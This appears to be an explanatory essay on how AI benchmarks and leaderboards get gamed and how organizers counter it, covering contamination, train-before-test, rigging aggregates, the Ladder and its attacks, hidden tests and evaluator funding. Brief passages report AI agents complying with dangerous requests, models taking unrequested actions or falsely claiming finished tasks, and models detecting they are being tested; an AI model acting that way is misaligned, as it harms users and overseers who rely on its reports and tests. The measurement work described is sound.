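OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). This rate doesn't apply to the whole test, because OpenAI had picked problems that were difficult for a strong model. But those 82 problems alone make up 16% of the test.

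A model that remembers the original fix can pass even an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included information from the software's release notes about an option the hidden tests required. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the record rose over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

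To see how widespread the leaks were, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. The models were a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. In one example, Gemini did so when given only the problem's identification code.

This is strong evidence that the scores were inflated, but not that the order was wrong. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model had memorized. Five extra memorized problems add a full point to a model's score, more than the typical margin by which new entries broke the record in 2025. Even a modest difference in what the models had seen could decide first place.

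OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. It later audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. By then, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

A model with that pass rate solved about 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks were outside the agents' list of 200, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of those passes may be deserved, because an overly strict test still accepts some correct solutions. Others may be undeserved, because for 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. A ranking on the sound tasks alone would show whether the faults had changed the order, but the audit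 doesn't include one.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think nobody can effectively detect or forbid training models on the type of task a test uses, so they suggest giving every model that training. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

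Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried the idea on 61 open models and 24 tests, each with at least 1,000 training examples. They trained a separate copy of every model for every test, 1,464 copies in all, and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the rankings from different tests agreed. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

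Without the extra training, τ averaged 0.52, which means that two tests put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. With the training, τ averaged 0.76, or about 88% of pairs of models. τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests. Between the two mathematics tests, which might have been expected to agree even without the training, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

The extra training could have distorted all the rankings in the same way, so their agreement doesn't prove that the shared order is right. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was too recent to be in any model's training data. Base models were ranked this way without extra training, yet the ranking agreed well with the test rankings after training, with an average τ of 0.78. For chatbots, τ was only 0.51, probably because chat training makes models worse at predicting ordinary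 text.

The choice of models and tests may make the method look better than it is. The largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and almost any reasonable test would put those two in the right order. Agreement on the order of closely matched models is probably lower than 88%. The researchers also left out six tests where the extra training had gone badly, for example because more than a fifth of the models hadn't improved.

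Equal preparation also changes what the ranking measures. Zhang and colleagues say it ranks models by their potential, meaning how well they could do after adaptation. This is useful to a company adapting an open model to its own work. Someone choosing a finished chatbot needs to know how well it works now, and the researchers recommend keeping ordinary testing for that purpose.

Training every model for every test is expensive, although fewer tests may be enough if their rankings agree. Many recent tests also have no training examples. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need them. Training the models this way made the rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, agree much more closely.

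Access to closed models is a harder problem, because the organizer has to train each model and some companies don't easily allow this. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies and hope the method will give them a reason to allow more access. Until they do, the method can't correct a ranking that includes their models, and the companies with the best-known models have little to gain from a comparison that removes an advantage.

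### When competition settles in the right order

Equal preparation might also discourage developers from preparing in the first place. Chen and colleagues study this with a model of a test as a game. Each developer has a model with a fixed latent quality and decides how much effort, e, to put into benchmark-specific training. This is training that raises the score on one test more than the ability that the test is meant to measure. The developer's payoff is

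payoff = reward for its rank − c(e)

where c(e) is the cost of the effort. The game is in equilibrium when no developer could do better by changing only its own effort.

The model assumes that a better system scores higher at equal effort and that additional effort brings smaller and smaller gains. It also assumes that the extra effort a weaker system needs to match a stronger one doesn't shrink as the target score rises.

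Under these assumptions, any equilibrium ranks the systems by latent quality, except that some may tie. To see why, suppose a weaker system is ahead of a stronger one. The stronger system's developer can reach the higher score with no more extra effort than the weaker system's developer needed. If the higher place is worth the effort to the weaker system's developer, it is also worth it to the other, who will therefore overtake.

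In equilibrium, no developer prepares for the test, as long as ties don't favour the weaker system. The developer in last place gains nothing from effort that doesn't move it up, so it makes none. The next developer can then keep its place without effort, and so on up to the top.

But this equilibrium exists only if, for every system below first place,

cost of overtaking the system just above ≥ extra reward for its place

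Suppose two systems would score 80% and 79% without preparation, each extra point costs $1 million, and first place is worth $10 million more than second. The weaker system's developer can take the lead for a little over $1 million. The other developer then pays to retake it, and both keep spending more until the weaker system's developer would have to spend over $10 million to lead. It then does better to stop preparing. The leader can then stop too, which makes overtaking cheap again. If overtaking had cost at least $10 million from the start, neither developer would have prepared, and the better system would have ranked first.

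When the condition fails, the theory predicts that the order won't settle, so the list at any given moment may be right or wrong. The condition is hardest to meet when systems are close in strength or when one place in the ranking brings most of the reward. In Raman and colleagues' model of Arena, developers care about their win rate instead of their rank. Win rates rise gradually with strength, so narrowly passing a rival brings no sudden jump in reward, and the competition can settle if the returns to investment diminish quickly enough.

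Chen and colleagues say that current tests generally have no equilibrium. They prove the condition under which this happens, but they don't measure what a higher rank is worth to real developers. Their model also assumes that scores don't vary by chance and that all developers have the same costs. They show that a developer who can prepare at half the usual cost behaves as if every place were worth twice as much. One developer who is very good at gaming the test could therefore be enough to keep the order from settling.

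Preparing every system equally before the test makes it harder for one to overtake another, because each is then close to the best it can do. Chen and colleagues estimated the effect with five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. Without equal preparation, 18 extra training steps, or 144 examples, were enough to change the order. After every model had trained for 3,000 steps, changing the order would take at least 384,668 more steps.

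That last figure is very uncertain because it comes from curves that were fitted to about 3,000 training steps and extended more than a hundred times further. The models also differed greatly in size, and rival systems of similar quality would be easier to reorder.

### Rigging a test made of many tasks

How the organizer combines scores also affects how easily a developer can reach first place. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats a test with many tasks as an election. Each task is a voter that ranks the models by their scores, and training a model on a task is like bribing that voter to rank the model higher.

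For each model, the researchers calculated the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train on to reach first place. They assumed the model would score perfectly on those tasks and the same as before on the others. They used results for 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table shows how many tasks the median model would need.

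| How the ranking combines tasks | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Average win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under pairwise majority, the winner has to match or beat each other model on at least half of the tasks.

An average score is easy to rig because a few large gains can make up for many small deficits. Suppose a model averages 70% on the 57 subjects and the leader averages 80%. To catch up, the model needs 570 more points across all subjects. If it scores 40% on its weakest subjects, raising ten of them to 100% is enough, since each adds 60 points. Under average win rate, a perfect score on a task counts no more than a narrow win, so the developer has to improve the model's rank on many more tasks.

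The median model starts far from first place, and strong models need less training to reach it. With training on at most five MMLU subjects, three of the 22 models (14%) could come first under average score, but only one could under pairwise majority or average win rate. These counts include the model that was already first, so two other models could have replaced it under average score and none could have under the other two rules.

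Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under average win rate, so no known method is fast in every large case. This difficulty gives an organizer little protection, because standard software found exact answers for both of these tests.

The assumptions favour the cheating developer. In practice, training on leaked questions may raise a score only partway and may lower scores on other tasks, so rigging a real ranking would probably take more tasks than the table shows. But a model whose training data happened to include ten subjects of a test would get the same advantage by accident.

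Adding a weak model can change which model has the highest average win rate, as in the example with models A, B and C. Pairwise majority avoids this because the result between two models doesn't depend on any third one. But it can produce a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. HELM, a Stanford project that tests language models, originally used average win rate. It chose the average score for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly because win rates depend on which other models are listed. That choice removed the advantage of entering weak models, but it probably made the ranking easier to rig by training on a few tasks.

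## Rules and alternatives for rankings that are competed for

Rank intervals, disclosure rules, style control and equal preparation each address one way a ranking can go wrong. An organizer can also change the competition itself, for example by giving entrants less feedback, hiding the questions, or reporting something other than a rank. These changes weaken some premises of the case against competitive rankings, but developers can adapt to each change.

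### The Ladder

Developers often tune a system by trying many changes and keeping those that raise its score. This is the second premise of the argument, that developers train on or select by whatever decides the rank. An organizer can weaken it by showing fewer scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that does this for contests like Kaggle's, where entrants submit answers to a fixed set of examples. For a score where higher is better, it works as follows:

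1. The organizer chooses a margin, η, such as one percentage point.
2. An entrant submits answers, and the organizer scores them in private.
3. If the score beats the entrant's displayed best by more than η, the organizer displays the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, the organizer displays the old best again.

The table follows one entrant through six submissions with a margin of one point.

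| Submission | Private score | Score needed for a change | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | Any | 70% |
| 2 | 70.8% | Above 71% | 70% |
| 3 | 71.4% | Above 71% | 71% |
| 4 | 71.9% | Above 72% | 71% |
| 5 | 69.5% | Above 72% | 71% |
| 6 | 72.6% | Above 72% | 73% |

The entrant can't tell that the fourth submission was slightly better than the third, or that the fifth was much worse, so they don't know which small changes to keep.

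Small differences in score on an ordinary leaderboard can reveal a lot about the hidden answers. On a test with only yes-or-no questions, someone with no skill could submit many sets of random answers, keep the sets that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. Each of those sets matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) tried a version of this attack on a leaderboard with 1,000 examples. The score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions, although the same method would still get only 50% on new examples.

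Blum and Hardt measure a leaderboard's error as the gap between an entrant's displayed score and the true accuracy of the entrant's best submission. With k submissions and n examples, this attack can push the error of an ordinary leaderboard up to roughly √(k/n). With a suitable margin, the Ladder's error is very likely to stay below a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On a test of 4,000 examples, going from 40 submissions to 4,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 but the second by only 1.11. The Ladder does so well because a score that has to rise by at least a point each time can rise at most about 100 times. The feedback can therefore take only a limited number of forms, so an entrant can learn only so much about the hidden answers, however many submissions they make. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below a constant times √(log k / n).

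This protection makes the leaderboard less precise. By Zheng's rule of thumb, a leaderboard needs about 1,000 examples to be accurate to within ten percentage points and about a million to be accurate to within one. A hidden test with 500 tasks would be accurate to within about 13 points, which is too imprecise to separate the leading AI systems. These figures are for the worst possible attack, though, and most entrants do much less damage.

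Blum and Hardt therefore also offer a version without a fixed margin, which requires a smaller improvement when the new answers are very similar to the old ones. They tried it on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality. The top ten were in almost the same order as on Kaggle's own leaderboard, and the differences weren't statistically significant. But that contest had little overfitting, so the trial shows only that the method does no harm.

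Zheng found a way to game this version. The attacker submits answers that are half yes and half no, then swaps one yes with one no in each new submission. A lucky swap corrects two answers and raises the score by 2/n. Because the two submissions are nearly identical, the required improvement is only about 1.4/n, so every lucky swap shows up on the leaderboard.

Entrants can weaken even the fixed-margin version by using multiple accounts. In Zheng's bound, the error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so using eight accounts instead of one doubles it. An entrant who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, just as on an ordinary leaderboard. An AI developer could do much the same by entering variants of a model under different names.

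The Ladder also can't stop entrants from training on leaked questions or practising on similar ones, because it limits only what they learn from their scores. If the answers are public, as on SWE-bench Verified, developers can score their own systems as often as they like and don't need the leaderboard's feedback.

### Hidden and replaced questions

Hiding a test's questions makes it harder to train on them directly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), for example, introduces a test in which models play unfamiliar games, and its official leaderboard uses a "semi-private" set of games. The leaderboard also excludes results from harnesses (software built around a model) designed for this kind of task, which keeps much of the test-specific engineering out of the official comparison. A separate community leaderboard accepts those results, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, doesn't verify them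 by default and warns against reading them as progress towards general intelligence.

When the test came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led the official list with 0.50%, followed by models from Google with 0.40%, OpenAI with 0.20% and xAI with 0.10%. The test was extremely hard for all four models. Even a hidden test that is well protected against gaming can produce a poor ranking when, as here, the scores are too close to zero for their order to mean much.

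Users of a hidden test also have to trust its operator. OpenAI was able to find hundreds of broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because the tasks were public. Outsiders cannot check secret questions for such faults or confirm that no developer saw them early. A hidden test also becomes less secret as it is used. Closed models usually run on their developers' computers, so the operator has to send the questions there, and each published score reveals a little about the answers.

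Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from leaks, but then scores from different dates are hard to compare. If the best score rises from 70% to 75% after a change of questions, the models may have improved or the new questions may be easier. When models were tested on new images for ImageNet, for example, their order hardly changed, but their scores fell, and someone tracking progress could have mistaken this for a sharp decline. The operator can correct for any change in difficulty by running some older models on the new questions, as long as their developers still offer them.

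Someone also has to write the new questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes a platform that ranks the people who write and review tests as well as the models. Writers earn points for the quality of each test, reviewers rise in rank when their ratings match the consensus, and better tests count for more in the models' scores. These rankings can be gamed too. Since writers' points add up, ten tests rated 6 would earn more than five rated 9. Reviewers who want a high rank have an incentive to give the ratings they expect from other reviewers, even when those ratings are wrong.

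### Measures that don't depend on rivals

A tester can report what a system can do instead of where it ranks. For example, the tester might report the share of tasks the system completes at a stated difficulty, or the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This mainly weakens developers' reason to aim for a rank. If buyers would accept any system that could reliably do a day's accounting work, narrowly passing a rival would earn a developer nothing. But developers would still gain from inflating their scores to reach that level, and readers can always sort the scores into a ranking.

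Arena published a measure of this kind on 3 December 2026, described in 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models working as agents in isolated test environments, and had AI judges decide whether the model had helped. Compliance averaged about 15% of runs and ranged from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

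A company deciding whether to let a model act on its own needs these percentages more than the ranking, because even the safest of the 15 models may not be safe enough. But the percentages depend on how the tester counts failures. When Arena counted a request as a failure if the model complied in any of the five runs, the average rose to 28.8% and M3.1 Flash's figure to 68.3%.

Absolute measures also become less useful as systems improve and their scores approach the maximum. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

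Tests separate systems best when scores are near the middle of the scale. Suppose one system's odds of solving a problem are twice another's. If the weaker system solves 50%, the stronger one solves 67%, a gap of 17 points. If the weaker one solves 5%, the gap is 4.5 points, and if it solves 97.6%, the gap is 1.2 points. Scores on Tier 4 passed through the middle range in just over a year.

Harder tests can replace saturated ones, but somebody has to decide what they should measure. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks this is now harder than raising scores. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard". He adds that raising scores is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer method for it than anyone has for creating meaningful tests of the most advanced systems.

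### Indices that combine many tests

Combining many tests can reduce the advantages that some developers gain for reasons other than quality. Suppose these advantages have a standard deviation of 5 points on any single test. If they are independent across tests, averaging ten tests reduces the standard deviation to 1.6 points, while a real lead across all ten stays the same. Averaging helps less when one kind of preparation raises scores on many tests, as practice with multiple-choice questions did on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag.

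Two widely used indices combine tests in different ways. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates each test's difficulty along with each model's capability, so it can place models on one scale even if they haven't all taken the same tests. The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines results from a chosen set of tests. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch's index, while Artificial Analysis put Fable first and Astra second. This agreement is some evidence that the leaders' position doesn't depend on one organization's formula, though the evidence would be stronger if the two indices shared no tests.

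Including more tests makes a ranking harder to game, but a model close to the top may still need large gains on only one or two tests to take the lead. Gordienko and colleagues point out that better rules for combining tests make rigging harder but don't remove the reason to want a higher rank.

The weights in an index can influence what developers build as well as who comes first. If coding counts for 30% and law for 10%, a point gained in coding raises the score as much as three points in law, so a developer who finds both equally easy to improve should work on coding. In Raman and colleagues' model of competition, when an evaluator raises the weight of a capability, every developer gains more from improving it.

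*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) proposes choosing a test's weights by anticipating how developers will respond to them. It models a test designer who commits to a weight for each question and a laboratory that then decides where to invest. It estimates which questions matter from a survey of the tasks workers would like AI to take on, and estimates how far investment can improve the answers from a set of small models' results and public cost figures. This approach is sensible if training on a question also improves the work that the question represents. If training improves only the answer, putting a large weight on a question that seems valuable just gives laboratories more reason to game it.

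A combined score can also require two abilities that conflict. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It uses four public tests and one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse when faced with common tricks. A model can't score well just by refusing everything, which would otherwise be the easiest way to look safe. Developers can still train on the public tests, and the index's weights determine how many needless refusals they can accept in exchange for one fewer harmful answer.

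### When win rates reward similar models

Even a ranking that measures win rates perfectly can give developers a poor incentive. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) considers users who choose a model separately for each task. It assumes that they usually pick the better model but sometimes make mistakes, following a version of the Bradley-Terry formula. These users benefit from having models with different strengths, but a developer who cares only about win rate may do better by making another model like the existing one.

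To see why, suppose the existing model's answers are worth 5 points in coding and 3 in writing, and a developer building a new model has 10 points to divide between the two tasks. Using these points as the strengths in the Bradley-Terry formula, two possible designs compare as follows.

| New model | Coding | Writing | Win rate | Win rate weighted by value | Average value users receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
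| Same strengths as the old one | 6 | 4 | 73% | 3.66 | 4.73 |
| Specialized in writing | 2 | 8 | 52% | 4.02 | 6.41 |

The first design wins more often because it is slightly better at everything. The second wins nearly every writing task, but on a leaderboard a huge win counts no more than a narrow one. Users would much prefer the second, because they could keep using the old model for coding.

Donahue and Raghavan suggest a weighted win rate, which multiplies the chance that users choose a model by the value of its answer. In the example, it favours the specialized model. They prove that it gives developers a better incentive to specialize and report that their results also hold on real benchmark data. To use it, a leaderboard would need a mark from voters, such as one to five stars, as well as a preference. This would reintroduce the inconsistent marking that Arena avoids by having voters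 compare answers. Voters would also still choose answers that are appealing but wrong, and give them high marks.

Developers don't always have an incentive to copy. If the new model in the example had only 8 points to divide, like the old one, its win rate would be 50% however it divided them. With fewer than 8, it would do better to specialize. Raman and colleagues found little sign on Arena that all developers were converging on the same strengths. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and weaker in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's belonged to a different group. Competition on win rates has not made the leading models interchangeable, although a better incentive might have made them more varied.

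### Who pays the evaluator

None of these remedies works unless the evaluator applies it fairly, and many evaluators earn money from the developers they rank. In September 2025, Arena began selling AI laboratories and other businesses detailed analyses based on its users' activity. By June 2026, the company's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Arena's chief executive acknowledged that this income depends on how much customers use the service and isn't recurring.

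In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the deal, quotes Arena as arguing that fixed tests stop working once models can detect that they are being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use.

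Along with the funding, Arena released an Alignment Index. It covers whether models take actions that users didn't ask for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely report that they have finished a task. In the preliminary ranking, several OpenAI models were near the top, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. Evidence from real use is harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions. But a high rank could be worth a lot to developers, some of whom are presumably Arena's customers.

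The headline of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* states the conflict of interest. Arena responds by citing what it calls "structural neutrality", and in 2025 LMArena had promised to remain "a neutral, open, community-driven space". There are good reasons to think it wouldn't sell a higher rank. The votes are blind, the ranking code is public, and Arena's customers compete with each other, so favouring one could drive away the rest. The paid service would also lose much of its appeal if readers stopped trusting the list.

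The more serious worry is rules that help all large customers at once. Arena decides how many variants a developer may test privately, how often each model appears and when to retire it. Its income grows when customers run more evaluations, so a strict limit on private testing could cost it money. Small developers and universities, which would gain most from such a limit, probably spend much less.

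None of this shows that payments have changed Arena's rules. The private tests that Singh and colleagues criticized took place before the paid service existed, so income from that service can't explain them. Arena's first safety ranking covered only open-weight models, which left out GPT, Claude and Gemini and spared some of the largest developers an awkward comparison. But open-weight models are easier to test without their developers' cooperation, and the news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that Arena will test closed models next.

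Arena is also not the only voting site that sells private evaluations. Sacra's *design arena*, a profile by an investment research firm, describes another that earns most of its money from businesses. AI laboratories pay it for private evaluations and for data on users' preferences. An evaluator that sells both is selling developers their scores and the means to raise them. Public or charitable funding would remove this conflict, but the evaluator would then depend on its funders. Publishing the data and the rules would let outsiders check for bias no matter who pays.

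### How researchers use rankings they distrust

Readers can also correct for gaming by giving a ranking less weight, contrary to the premise that nobody corrects for it. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers about how they choose language models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted. Seven knew that developers can game fixed tests, and all eight preferred rankings based on human votes. One compared a leaderboard to "a prior to somehow limit my search space", meaning a rough first guess about which models to try. Several waited weeks or months before using a newly top-ranked model.

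The study concludes that all eight researchers distrusted leaderboards but used them anyway. Its details support a weaker claim. Five of the eight knew little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and the interviewer showed them examples. One chart lists six participants as sceptics who still use rankings, and only three as using leaderboards to narrow their options. With eight participants, most of them students, the study also can't show how common these habits are.

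When the leaders are nearly tied, it is sensible to use a ranking only to make a shortlist, because their exact order hardly matters. If many readers did this, developers would have less reason to game the ranking. Recommendations from colleagues aren't an independent check if the colleagues found the model on a leaderboard.

Some researchers have to take rankings seriously even if they don't trust them. All three participants who worked on language processing said reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the best current models. One participant said reviewers asked why a study hadn't used a larger model, although the researcher couldn't afford the computing power. The researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy didn't report this pressure.

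Seven of the eight wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs to use, which was the most requested missing feature. Five wanted separate results for particular tasks. Both would help readers choose a model for their own work, because the model ranked highest overall may be too expensive or strong in the wrong areas.
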